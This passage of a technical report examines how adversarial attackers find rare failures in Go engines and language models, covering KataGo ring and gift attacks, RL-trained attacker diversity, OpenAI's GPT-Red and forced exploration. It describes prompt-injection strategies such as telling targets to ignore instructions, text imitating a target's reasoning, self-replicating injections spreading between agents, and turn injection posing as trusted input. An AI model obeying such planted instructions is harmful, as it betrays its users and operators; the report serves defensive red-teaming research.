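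Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences with fresh attacks. One was KataGo's continued retraining on selected positions. Another alternated nine times between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. For the third, they built a new engine around a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case KataGo's network design was to blame. None of the defences held:

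| Defended engine | New attack | Engine's visits per move | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Same ring attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Last adversary of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
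| KataGo after nine rounds | Same separate attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

Retraining made attacks harder. For example, the separately trained attack on the nine-round version almost stopped working at 4,096 visits, where the original adversary had won 97.3% of games against the original KataGo. The defences took few resources and worked well against known attacks. But the networks didn't learn to judge rings in general, and changing the ring's size or the stones inside it was enough to bring the weakness back. Tseng and colleagues note that people find these variations about equally easy to defend against.

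In the gift attack, which needs no ring, the adversary arranges positions in which KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit. KataGo then needs to capture one stone in return, but the rules forbid this because it would recreate an earlier board position. This lets the adversary keep a group of stones that should have died. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network's input marks the moves this rule forbids.

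The gift attack gets much weaker when KataGo searches more, but in the ring attacks even a great deal of search often fails to correct the value network's error. This suggests that the gift attack exploits a different mix of errors. The project's page *Positional adversarial training* suggests that KataGo searches too little in the relevant part of the board to find the loss. If so, the value network misjudges the exchange at first, and the policy allocates too few simulations there to correct it.

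The vision transformer also had a weakness in the opening. *Vision transformer*, another page on the website, reports that the engine lost a game to the professional Ryan Li after going wrong in a complicated corner sequence that had troubled earlier engines. KataGo's developers had corrected this weakness in their own engine with hand-made training positions. The new engine's training did not include those positions, and self-play reproduced the weakness. Li agreed to avoid the sequence in a rematch, and the engine won. We can't tell from the list of moves whether the policy or the value estimate was at fault.

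The latest KataGo network in these published win rates is from May 2024. A major KataGo release in 2026 added support for transformer networks, which the release notes describe as generally much stronger for the same amount of computation. But playing strength is poor evidence of safety against these attacks, and the earlier vision transformer also lost to a ring attack. It is not known whether today's networks would withstand a newly trained adversary.

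### How far the comparison with red-teaming holds

An adversary with random weights can try any of the few hundred legal moves in Go, which is partly why Wang and colleagues chose random weights. Tseng and colleagues found the gift attack by starting from an early version of the adversary that had not yet settled on rings. A language model that writes attacks can't start from random weights, because it would produce only gibberish. The model it starts from already strongly favors some kinds of message, and if it almost never writes a certain kind, training has no successes of that kind to reinforce. Go is easier for the attacker in this respect, but language offers many more ways to attack, so a target may have more flaws to find.

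A finished game also has a definite result under fixed rules, whereas the judge in red-teaming can be wrong. Go scoring still depends partly on convention. The passing trick relied on computer scoring rules that gave KataGo no points for a large area because it still contained some of the adversary's stones. But the ring attack ends in an undeniable capture. Definite results mattered because the adversary learned its own value estimates from complete games. If it had used KataGo's value network to score unfinished games, it would have abandoned the winning plan, because that network put KataGo's chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the end. A red team risks abandoning successful attacks in the same way if it asks the target, or a model with similar training, which unfinished conversations look promising.

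The adversary relied on KataGo's policy network to predict replies, and it lost some games as a result. It lost 9 of 50 games against KataGo with 1 million visits per move, and in 5 of those 9 it had reached a winning position and then made a mistake. It had predicted KataGo's replies as if KataGo did not search. When the researchers made the adversary simulate KataGo's search too, it found the right move in all five positions, using between 10 and 100,000 simulated visits per reply depending on the position. A red team can avoid prediction errors by querying the real target at every step, but each query adds to the expense.

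Adam Gleave, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that if researchers can't solve the problem in a domain as simple as Go, there is little prospect of fixing similar weaknesses in ChatGPT soon. The comparison leaves out some defences that Go engines lack. A chatbot can refuse a request, and its operator can monitor conversations or block an account. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update while an attacker is still learning, which their frozen engines could not do.

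The adversary also needed a frozen copy of its target and a very large number of games. A developer's own red team can have both. Outside testers often can't, but they may still be able to find a flaw in an open system and try it on a closed one. Without further training, the adversary that had learned to beat KataGo won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman engines.

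## Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

An attacker that writes text starts with a language model's tendencies, unlike the adversary that beat KataGo. Reinforcement learning can change those tendencies, but how much it helps find an improbable failure depends on whether any test the attacker writes during training triggers that failure.

### How reward changes the proposer

A common training method, group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares tests within a group. The attacker writes several tests for the same goal, the judge gives each one a reward *r*ᵢ, and the program computes

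*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training raises the probability of tests with a positive *A* and lowers it for tests with a negative *A*. If one test in a group of 16 succeeds, its *A* is about 3.9 and each failed test's is about −0.26. If all 16 fail, every *A* is zero and the attacker learns nothing from the group.

Most programs also subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which keeps the attacker's text natural. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new distribution *p* and the old distribution *q*,

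KL(*p*‖*q*) = Σ *p*(x) ln(*p*(x) / *q*(x)),

multiplied by a weight β. It is zero when the two distributions are the same. The best possible distribution under this penalty has an exact formula, which GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use to explain why trained models lose diversity:

*p*\*(x) = *q*(x) × exp(*r*(x)/β) / Z.

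Here *r*(x) is the average reward for test x, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The objective, which is the average reward minus the penalty, equals β ln Z − β KL(*p*‖*p*\*). Only the KL divergence depends on *p*, and it is smallest when *p* equals *p*\*, so *p*\* is the optimum.

If *q*(x) is zero, *p*\*(x) is zero too, however large the reward. Language models do not give exact zeros on their own, and *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a proof that, without such zeros, the optimum gives every option a nonzero probability. The paper presents this as protection against mode collapse, but a probability of one in a billion would satisfy the theorem. Truncation during training can still reduce a test's probability to zero, and the attacker then never earns a reward for it.

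A test with a small positive probability can gain enormously. If success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, the optimum multiplies a successful test's probability by exp(1/β) relative to a failed one. The next table shows the effect on a failure class with a mass of one in a million when every other test fails:

| β | Gain over a failed test | Failure mass at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 148 times | 0.015% |
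| 0.1 | 22,000 times | 2.2% |
| 0.05 | 485 million times | 99.8% |
| 0.005 | 7 × 10⁸⁶ times | almost 100% |

Training raises the rare class much less if the target also has a common failure. Suppose a common class has a mass of 0.04, the rare one still has a mass of one in a million, and all tests in both classes earn a reward of 1. Training multiplies both masses by the same number, so their ratio stays at 40,000 to 1. With β = 0.1, the common class ends up with 99.9% of the attacker's tests and the rare class with about one in 40,000. The rare class is then 25 times as probable as before training, but without the common class it would have reached 2.2%. A lower β doesn't help, because even if the attacker stopped writing unsuccessful tests, the rare class would still get only one test in 40,000.

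Small differences in reward can make the imbalance much worse. If attacks in the rare class earn 0.9 on average instead of 1, the ratio becomes about 109,000 to 1 with β = 0.1 and 881 million to 1 with β = 0.01. GX-Chen and colleagues therefore raise the reward of good outputs that the starting model rates as improbable. If each class in the example were a single test and both tests earned the same reward, giving the rarer one an extra β × ln 40,000, or about 10.6β, would make them equally probable. Their method improved diversity without reducing quality in language and chemistry models. However, this extra reward can apply only to successes the attacker has already produced.

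A stronger KL penalty can also preserve diversity, but only as much as the starting model had. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximising average reward, which the penalty counteracts but does not remove. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested penalties from 0.001 to 0.3 on a small model. On one task, PantryPlan, the strongest penalty kept a diversity score of 0.93, close to the starting model's 0.91, and the model solved 82.5% of problems within eight attempts. On another task, MathIR, the model solved only 20.7% with the same penalty, compared with 81.6% with a method that replayed earlier correct solutions.

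### Training learns only from what it samples

The formula gives the end point of training that takes every possible test into account, but the attacker learns only from the tests it writes. If *q* stayed fixed, a run of 36,864 tests, the size of each run in the next experiment, would contain about 1,475 tests from a class with a mass of 0.04 and, on average, 0.04 tests from a class with a mass of one in a million. About 96% of such runs would have no example of the rarer class to learn from, so the 22,000-fold gain in the formula could not begin.

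Training on the common class does not solve this. Even if the rare class had its maximum mass of one in 40,000 from the first test, the run would contain only about 0.9 examples of it on average. A neural network can generalise, so rewards for one kind of attack may make a similar kind more probable. But they may make a dissimilar kind less probable, and the program would have no example of that kind to counteract this.

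### Diversity rose, then fell

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured the loss of diversity during training, aiming to reproduce a result that Bullwinkel and colleagues had reported earlier that year. Tava trained Qwen2.5-14B to attack Phi-4-mini, a smaller open model. For each update, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests from AdvBench, and a classifier judged the target's replies. After every two attacker updates, Tava trained the target to refuse the attacks that had worked. There were three runs of 12 such rounds each, with β = 0.005.

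To measure diversity, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks on each of 26 other requests. A separate model turned each attack into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and Tava averaged the distances between attacks on the same request. The table gives this average relative to the untrained attacker's. The success rates are for attacks on the original target, before it learned to refuse any of them.

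| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early diversity | 1.41 | 1.66 | 1.01 |
| Diversity after 24 updates | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Success on the first attempt, before and after training | 4%, 73% | 0%, 58% | 0%, 81% |
| Success within eight attempts, before and after training | 15%, 100% | 23%, 100% | 19%, 100% |

By the end of training, all three attackers had lost more than a third of their original diversity while succeeding far more often. In the first two runs, diversity rose before it fell, and in Run 1 it stayed above its starting level for eight updates. In either run, a team that checked only after one or two updates would have concluded that training made the attacks more varied.

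Part of the fall in diversity may come from the attacks getting longer, because longer texts tend to have more similar representations. The attacks grew to between 1.2 and 2.1 times their original length. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the final diversity was between 0.67 and 0.72.

The mix of successful attacks also changed. In the first three updates, 53% of successes asked for the content in another form, such as a list, and 14% presented the request as fiction or a hypothetical. In the last three, 16% asked for another form and 63% used fiction or a hypothetical. If all kinds of attack had earned the same average reward, the formula would have kept their original proportions. The change suggests that attacks using fiction or hypotheticals worked better, or that the target learned to resist the other kinds sooner. The attacker found only a handful of successful disguised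 requests, such as encoded or misspelled ones, in either period (0.6% of 541 early successes and 0.1% of 5,616 late ones).

Repeating the training with a new random seed can change the mix of successful attacks. In Run 1, 79% of successes in the last update were fictional or hypothetical, while in Run 3 no kind made up more than 32%. Several trained attackers may therefore find more kinds of failure together than one attacker would in a longer run.

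Tava stopped training partly because of the budget and partly because diversity had fallen below a preset threshold in all three runs. Since that decision depended on the results, the confidence intervals overstate the certainty of the findings, as Tava acknowledges. Tava never scored the separate test sets or trained an attacker against a fixed target, so the experiment can't show how much of the drop in diversity came from training the two models together. Eight attacks per request are too few to show whether training eliminated a rare class of attack.

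### GPT-Red and its many targets

The attacker and target also learn from each other in OpenAI's GPT-Red, but with many targets and far more computing power. Wallace and colleagues, who described the system in July 2026, call this method self-play. For each training example, the program chooses a task, a target, a harmful goal and a place where the attacker may insert text. The attacker can test attacks on the target and study the results before submitting one. The program then inserts the attack, and the target continues its task. The attacker earns a reward if the attack is valid and achieves the harmful goal, and the target earns one for resisting and completing its original task.

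In one experiment, an untrained attacker succeeded more often when it could learn from earlier replies than when it made the same number of independent attempts. The program often also gives the attacker the probability of each token in the target's reply. These probabilities can reveal progress before an attack works, because a change might make the harmful reply more probable even though the target still refuses. This is the kind of partial credit that reduced the five-choice search from millions of tests to 100.

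In early experiments with a single target, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies. Wallace and colleagues also tried training only the attacker, which did well mainly against the target it had trained on and was more likely to collapse.

Training against many targets, each robust to different kinds of attack, made the attacks more diverse. In the two-class example, if one target resists the common attack but not the rare one, the common class earns a reward of 0 against that target and the rare class earns 1. With β = 0.1, the ratio of common to rare attacks at the optimum falls from 40,000:1 to about 1.8:1. However, the attacker still has to sample the rare attack before it can learn from it.

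Wallace and colleagues tested whether their attacker adapted to each target by training an early version against nine fixed models, then trying the attacks it found for one model on the other eight. Many did not work on the others, which is good evidence that the attacker tailored its attacks rather than finding one that worked on everything. The test doesn't show how many classes of failure it found in each model. Wallace and colleagues judged diversity within a single task by their own reading of the attacks.

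Some complex strategies appeared only late in training. Early attacks often told the target to ignore its previous instructions. Later, GPT-Red learned to write text that resembled the target's reasoning, and the target treated that text as its own. As the targets learned to resist one strategy, GPT-Red succeeded less often until it found another.

This suggests that training can reach strategies that an attacker seldom uses at first, though the starting model may already have written them occasionally. People might also have found them, since another research group discovered the imitation of reasoning at about the same time. In one set of tests, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks, and GPT-5.6, which trained on attacks from GPT-Red, resisted 95.9%.

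*OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports a later discovery, which OpenAI disclosed in September. In simulations, GPT-Red found hidden instructions that agents copied into their own emails and files, so the instructions could spread to other agents. OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulations.

### The comparison with people

Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-Red with human red-teamers on scenarios from a prompt-injection competition held in late 2025. They replaced the human attacks with ones the models wrote, and used GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-5.5, the model they trained to make GPT-Red, did about as well as the humans when it had one attempt and no access to the target. It did much better when it could test its attacks on the target first, and GPT-Red did better still. InternetUA's *OpenAI створила ШІ-хакера для пошуку вразливостей* (2026) reports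 OpenAI's figures, in which GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of attack scenarios and the humans in 13%.

The gap is large, but it measures how many scenarios each side could break when the competition had set both the scenarios and the attackers' goals. Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red is not necessarily better than people in general, because people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that it missed. An attacker could succeed in 84% of scenarios using only a few strategies, and a person with a lower success rate might still find one that nobody had tried.

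GPT-Red also did better than GPT-5.5 on ten new data-theft tasks against a coding agent, in three runs each. Both models made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks on harder ones. In another test, GPT-Red practised on a simulation of an office vending machine run by an AI agent, then attacked the real one. It achieved all three of its goals, including changing a price and cancelling another customer's order.

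These results show that GPT-Red's training carried over to new tasks, but it had less training on images, long conversations and requests for harmful content than on text-based prompt injection. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-Red succeeded in under 4% of its attempts against GPT-5.6 in the competition scenarios. The rate was low partly because GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. An attacker that uses different methods might do better.

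### Retraining the target and restarting the attacker

In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) aimed to produce a similar variety of targets from a single model by periodically training a copy of it to refuse the attacks found so far. The attacker then restarted from its original weights, with its memory of earlier tests erased, and attacked the retrained copy. The researchers kept the successful attacks from all rounds in a separate collection.

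Both steps help in the two-class example. Retraining reduces the reward for the common class to zero, so at the optimum that class no longer outnumbers the rare one by 40,000 to 1. Restarting the attacker stops it from spending most of the next round on the common class, which it has just learned to write. But restarting also returns the rare class to a mass of one in a million, which erases any gain from the previous round.

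Yun and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter attacker against four small open models. They combined their method with a training objective from generative flow networks (GFlowNets), a technique for sampling outputs in proportion to a chosen score. For each test, this objective is

(ln *p*(x) + ln Z − ln *q*(x) − *r*(x)/β)².

The GFlowNet attacker's training loss is zero for every test when its distribution over tests, *p*, matches the KL-regularised optimum. The attacker can train on stored tests as well as new ones, so it can learn repeatedly from a rare success. But in one set of examples where the target was not retrained, the attacker kept asking for ways to find someone's home address.

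They then fine-tuned each of the four targets on attacks from one method at a time and tested it against attacks from all the methods. Targets trained on the combined method's attacks resisted 99.7% of attacks on average, compared with 91.0% for GFlowNet alone and 82.9% for a method with a novelty reward. The periodic retraining added 1 hour and 18 minutes, or about 6%, to the 22 hours and 34 minutes of attacker training.

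Yun and colleagues also report an improvement in attack success from 0.07% to 31.28%, but the two numbers come from different attackers and different targets, so the more than 400-fold increase doesn't measure how much one attacker improved against a fixed target. The combined method's attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time against a target trained on GFlowNet attacks, while GFlowNet attacks succeeded 0.07% of the time against a target trained on the combined method's attacks. Still, the 31.28% success rate shows that the combined method found many weaknesses that training on GFlowNet attacks had left open.

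Diversity levelled off after five rounds. Yun and colleagues take this as a sign that a few rounds are enough to cover the different kinds of attack, but the restarted attacker may also have run out of kinds it could sample within a round. If a kind of attack has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each test, five rounds of 36,864 tests from the starting model would include it only about 17% of the time.

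The defence rates also depend on which attackers are in the comparison. KataGo was still vulnerable to a separately trained adversary after nine rounds of similar training. A red team could test the retrained model with an attacker that wasn't used in its training. It should also run every new attack on the original target, because retraining may have introduced a failure that users would never encounter, or hidden another behind a general refusal to discuss the subject.

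Yun and colleagues found that attacks could score as diverse on a common measure, the distance between numerical representations of their meaning, and still mostly belong to one category of harm. They therefore also measured how often two attacks fell into different categories. Tava's results rely mainly on distances of this kind, so they show that the attacks became more alike but not how many failure classes the attacker lost.

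### Can training go beyond the starting model?

Since 2025, researchers who train models to reason have debated the closely related question of whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve problems that it could not solve before. They often measure this with *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that reinforcement learning often improved results with one attempt but did not expand the set of problems that models could solve with many attempts, and sometimes narrowed it. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) interprets this pattern as reinforcement learning shifting probability among solutions that the starting model could already produce.

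Liu and colleagues argued in 2025 that the pattern applies mainly to subjects on which the starting model had already trained well. Their method, ProRL, trains for longer and occasionally resets the reference model *q* to a recent copy of the model in training. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey first posted in 2024, the resets prevent the KL penalty from halting progress. They also let successful answers keep gaining probability over failed ones. But at the optimum, two equally rewarded classes would keep their 40,000 to 1 ratio however many resets there were.

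Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, compared ProRL models with their starting model question by question, using up to 16,384 attempts per question. The results differ by task:

| Task | Attempts per question | Starting model | ProRL model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard graph colouring | 1 | 12% | 96% |
| Hard graph colouring | 2,048 | 100% | 100% |
| Counting legs | 1 | 4% | 28% |
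| Counting legs | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |
| AIME 2024, a mathematics competition | 8,192 | 93.3% | 83.3% |

On graph colouring, training made solutions much easier to sample but did not make any more questions solvable at the larger budget. On the last two tasks, the starting model solved more questions than the trained model given enough attempts. But on three other tasks, the ProRL model stayed ahead up to the largest number of attempts Wu and colleagues show, so training did increase the number of questions the model could solve in practice.

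The second version of ProRL solved 48 questions that the starting model had missed, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. Some of these changes could be due to chance, since a model that solves a question once in thousands of attempts may miss it in the next test. But chance alone should produce about as many gains as losses. Losses also exceeded gains for every other model in the main comparison, although the difference was small for some of the larger ones.

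Wu and colleagues also measured each model's perplexity on solutions that Claude Sonnet 4 had written for AIME 2024 questions that both models had missed. Perplexity is higher when a text is less probable. It rose from 8.76 to 14.91 after training, which makes the exact wording of a 100-token text about 10²³ times less probable. The probability of other wordings of the same solution may have fallen less, but this suggests that training can make solutions that a model already fails to sample even less probable.

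Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on given solutions, can avoid these losses. Wu and colleagues compared it with a reinforcement learning method, using the same starting model and data for both. With 256 attempts per question, the fine-tuned model solved at least as many questions as the starting model on all six benchmarks, while the model trained by reinforcement learning solved fewer on four of them. Written examples can introduce solutions that the model would seldom find alone, but someone has to supply the examples.

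Another option is to train the attacker on smaller steps. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can build new abilities by improving simple sub-tasks a model can already solve, then combining them. In the five-choice example, the starting model makes all five choices correctly about 3 times in 10 million, but 36,864 practice attempts at one choice would include more than 1,800 correct ones. If practice raised the success rate for each choice to 90%, and the attacker could combine the choices without losing accuracy, it would get all five right 59% of the time.

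So the two sides disagree less about sampling than about how often training gives the model useful smaller steps to learn from. A model that never finds a complete solution can't learn from a reward for finding one, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* concludes that some outside structure has to make the reward informative first. But if rewards for easier tasks lead towards a complete solution, a model can learn to produce one that it would almost never have sampled at the start.

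### From reasoning to attacks

A red-teaming attacker learns by the same methods, so the same limits on sampling apply to it, and so do the same solutions. A tester can reward partial progress, start with weaker targets, as the researchers did with KataGo, or give the attacker written examples. GPT-Red trains against older and newer targets at the same time, so successes against the weaker targets may help it learn attacks for the stronger ones.

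A loss of diversity is more serious in red-teaming than in mathematics. A mathematics model needs only one correct solution to a problem, so its pass@*k* could stay the same or improve even if training reduced its methods from ten to one. A red team that lost nine of its ten ways to attack a target would miss nine kinds of failure. Pass@*k* can therefore understate this loss, and so can an attack success rate that counts each scenario as broken after one success.

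More variation in wording does not guarantee more kinds of attack either. Wu and colleagues found that ProRL's average uncertainty about each next token rose from 0.44 to 0.52 on their scale, while the variety of its final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66. An attacker could likewise learn many ways to phrase the same attack.

Red-teaming also differs from training on a fixed set of mathematics problems when the attacker and target train together. The rewards for known attacks fall as the target changes, which favors new attacks. This may help GPT-Red find a wider range of attacks than the reasoning results alone would suggest. But Tava's target also changed throughout training, and the attacks still became more alike, so a changing target does not guarantee diversity.

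A direct comparison for attacks would sample the untrained attacker many times and check which failure classes it and the trained attacker each find that the other misses. In Tava's experiment, the untrained attacker succeeded on only 15% to 23% of requests within eight attempts, while the trained ones succeeded on all of them. This is strong evidence that the trained attackers perform better with few attempts, but in the graph-colouring task, the starting model caught up only when given many more. To have a 95% chance of sampling a failure class that it produces on average once in 1,000 attempts, the untrained attacker would need about 3,000 attempts per request. All 26 requests would take about 78,000 attempts, roughly twice the number of attacks that the attacker wrote in an entire training run.

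## Forced exploration

An attacker can't learn to write a kind of test that it never samples, and a tree search can postpone an improbable move almost indefinitely. The most direct fix is to have something other than the model choose some of the tests. The tester reserves a fixed share of the test budget for a *second proposer* and doesn't change that share, however badly those tests do.

### What a reserved share guarantees

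Let *q* be the main proposer's distribution, *u* the second proposer's, and ε the reserved share. The combined distribution gives a failure class F the mass

*q*′(F) = (1 − ε) *q*(F) + ε *u*(F).

Neither term can be negative, so the combined mass is at least ε × *u*(F), even if the main proposer can't generate any test in the class. It is also at least (1 − ε) × *q*(F), so a class that only the main proposer generates takes at most 1/(1 − ε) times as many tests to find as with the main proposer alone, or about 1% more when ε is 1%.

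Suppose a class has a mass of one in a million under the main proposer and one in 1,000 under the second. Reserving 1% of the tests raises the combined mass to about 11 in a million. By the hit-time formula for a fixed proposer, a 95% chance of finding the class then takes about 273,000 tests instead of 3 million. The next table also shows the cost for a class that has a mass of one in 1,000 under the main proposer and zero under the second:

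| Share for the second proposer | Tests for a 95% chance: class the main proposer neglects | Class the second proposer can't write |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 million | 2,990 |
| 1% | 273,000 | 3,020 |
| 10% | 29,700 | 3,330 |
| 50% | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| 100% | 3,000 | never |

Even an equal split at most doubles the wait for anything the main proposer would have found, and in this example it cuts the wait for the neglected class by a factor of 500. More generally, an equal split between *k* proposers takes at most about *k* times as many tests as the best of them would take alone. The equal mixture of policies in Levin tree search has the same property.

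A 1% share is too small for many real budgets. In a run of 10,000 tests, it amounts to 100 tests, which have a 95% chance of hitting a class only if the second proposer gives that class a probability of about 3% or more.

The reserved tests also have to run. The Capital One system described earlier scores 500 candidates in each round and runs only the top one. If a second proposer supplied five of the 500, or 1% of the pool, its candidates might never reach the target, because the scoring network could rate all five poorly every time. The tester would have to reserve 1% of the rounds for the second proposer instead. A filter or a refusal at a later stage can also cancel the guarantee by keeping reserved tests from reaching the target.

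In a conversation, the tester must also decide how long the second proposer stays in control. Suppose a flaw appears only after three unusual messages in a row. The main proposer writes each of them with probability 1 in 10,000, and the second proposer with probability 1 in 10. If the second proposer takes over 1% of whole conversations, the failure mass is about 1 in 100,000. If the tester instead chooses the proposer separately for each message, with a 1% chance of picking the second, the failure mass is only about 1.3 in a billion.

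Switching message by message works better for other flaws. Suppose only one of the three messages is unusual, and the main proposer writes each of the other two half the time, while the second proposer writes each once in 100. Switching at each message gives a mass of about 27 in 100,000, compared with 2.5 in 100,000 for switching whole conversations. A tester who doesn't know which kind of flaw to expect can split the reserve between the two methods.

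### When the second proposer is blind too

The guarantee is weak when *u*(F) is small. If both proposers assign the class a mass of one in a million, the combined mass is one in a million whatever the share.

Uniform random text is the extreme case. It gives every possible test some probability, so every class has nonzero mass and the guarantee always holds. But *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) puts the number of possible 50-token texts at about 10²⁵⁰ for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, and notes that sampling them uniformly would waste nearly all of the search budget. If a flaw needs ten particular tokens at ten set positions, uniform text has a one in 10⁵⁰ chance of triggering it. Making 1% of the tests uniform text would add one in 10⁵² to the failure mass.

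Random exploration works much better in games because they have few possible moves each turn. A Go player has at most 361 points to choose from, so choosing uniformly at random will find any given move about once in 361 attempts.

### Noise and forced visits in game programs

Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives KataGo's rule for the root noise that AlphaZero-style programs use in training:

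*P* = 0.75 × *P*(network) + 0.25 × η,

where η is a random distribution over the legal moves. This is the mixture from above with a share of 25%, but it applies to the policy and not to the visits themselves, so PUCT still decides which moves to try.

The noise comes from a Dirichlet distribution, which KataGo makes very uneven. On an empty board, only about 19 of the 361 moves receive more than 1% of the noise, and more than half receive less than a billionth. This unevenness is useful when the program can run only a small number of simulations. For example, without noise, a move with a policy probability of 0.00001, a gap of 0.1 and *c* = 1.25 would get its first visit after 64 million simulations. If it receives 1% of the noise, its probability rises to about 0.0025 and it gets its first visit after about 1,000 simulations. If the program spread the noise evenly over all 361 moves, the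 first visit would take about 13,000 simulations.

KataGo's full searches grew to 1,000 visits during training, which is still too few for evenly spread noise to get this move searched. With uneven noise, the move gets a substantial boost in about one search in 19. The method depends on running many searches with fresh noise, as self-play training does. A red team that runs one long search would need to redraw the noise periodically, or the search will keep missing most of the neglected moves.

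In *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero*, Czech, Korus and Kersting (2020) argue against using this kind of noise in tournament play with large search budgets. Bad moves usually outnumber good ones, so a single draw of noise mostly sends the search to a few bad moves. They prefer uniform exploration at every level of the tree, not only at the root.

The method is a form of *epsilon-greedy* search, which usually follows its best estimate but takes a different step with a small probability. In 1% of simulations, the program picks a depth, strongly favoring positions near the root, and tries a new move there, choosing among untried moves in order of their policy probability. It keeps the results out of the averages of earlier positions, because a deliberately odd choice is weak evidence of how good those positions are.

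The wait for a first visit then depends on a move's rank, not its probability. The knight move described earlier, which CrazyAra overlooked, ranked 53rd of 73 with a probability of 0.0000269. With the same gap and constant as before, PUCT alone would first try such a move after about 9 million simulations. If half of the forced steps start at the root, the root gets one forced step every 200 simulations, so the program reaches the 53rd move within about 10,600 simulations.

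In crazyhouse, with five seconds per move, this change added about 100 Elo points, equivalent to scoring about 64% against the unchanged program. The gain in chess was smaller, at about 69 points for all the changes together. Czech and colleagues also reserved a further 1% of simulations for untried moves that give check. The search therefore tries every check near the root fairly soon, even when the policy gives it a low probability. The second proposer here is a rule based on advice that chess players have long followed.

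A first visit may not be enough. Wu noticed that even when noise led KataGo to a good move, the network's first evaluation of that move was sometimes poor, and the search then dropped it. KataGo therefore gives every root move that has had at least one visit a minimum number of visits,

√(2 × *P* × *N*),

where *P* includes the noise and *N* is the total number of visits so far. A move with a probability of 5% gets at least 10 of 1,000 visits. If it looked 0.5 worse than the best move, PUCT would give it about 3. The extra visits allow the search to discover a strong follow-up that the first evaluation missed. They don't help a move that has had no visits at all, so KataGo still needs the noise.

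According to Wu, forced visits make up at most a few percent of the total. But the policy learns from visit counts, so it would learn to play bad moves that the search visited only because it was forced to. KataGo therefore subtracts forced visits from the training data unless the search turned out to justify them. An attacker trained to imitate its whole test log would have the same problem, which its developers could address by leaving failed forced tests out of the training data.

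In a two-day training run without forced visits or this subtraction, KataGo reached a rating of 1,276, compared with 1,329 for the full version. The full version reached 1,276 with about a fifth less computation. Wu removed both features together, so the experiment can't show how much the forced visits contributed. It also measured playing strength, which a program can gain without finding more of its rare mistakes.

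KataGo had both the noise and the forced visits in 2019, but its later networks still misjudged the large rings that the trained adversary exploited. This is probably because this kind of noise changes one move at a time, while a ring takes a long series of moves that neither side would normally choose. If noise produced the right unusual move once in 100 turns, it would produce ten in a row about once in 10²⁰ attempts. The adversary found the rings because it pursued a different goal for the whole game, much as a second proposer does when it controls a whole conversation.

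Random steps also appear in *Bayesian optimisation*, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and then tests the point where it expects the greatest improvement. Bull (2011), in *Convergence Rates of Efficient Global Optimization Algorithms*, proved that such a search may never find the best point if it keeps re-estimating the model's settings from its own results in the standard way. Bull fixed this by estimating the settings differently, and used random steps to improve the search's speed. Choosing a small share of the points at random brought the worst-case speed close to the best possible for smooth functions.

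Random points alone would also ensure that a search eventually lands near the best point, but the wait grows quickly with the number of dimensions. A region one-tenth as wide as the search space in every direction fills 1% of a two-dimensional space and one ten-billionth of a ten-dimensional one. If 1% of the tests are chosen at random, it takes an average of 10,000 tests in two dimensions, and a trillion in ten, before one of those random tests lands in the region.

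### Making an attacker use a neglected technique

A language model that is free to choose its own attacks can overlook a technique that works well. Damianakis and Psounis cite an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in which the target was the smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash in a set of scenarios where it used tools. With 150 attempts per scenario, a general adaptive attacker broke 40% of the scenarios. The attacker broke 64% when it could use only turn injection, one of a family of techniques that format planted text to look as if it came from a more trusted source.

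The restriction therefore raised the attacker's success rate from 40% to 64%, although the general attacker could use the same technique. The general attacker must have spent too many of its attempts on other techniques. A tester who saw only its result would have thought the target considerably safer than it was.

Damianakis and Psounis express the problem as an inequality. Let *R*(c) be the share of scenarios in which the target survives a determined attacker who is restricted to class c of techniques. If an evaluation covers only the classes in a set S, then

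min *R*(c) over S ≥ min *R*(c) over all classes,

so the evaluation overstates the target's robustness unless S happens to include the weakest class. More attempts within S don't fix this.

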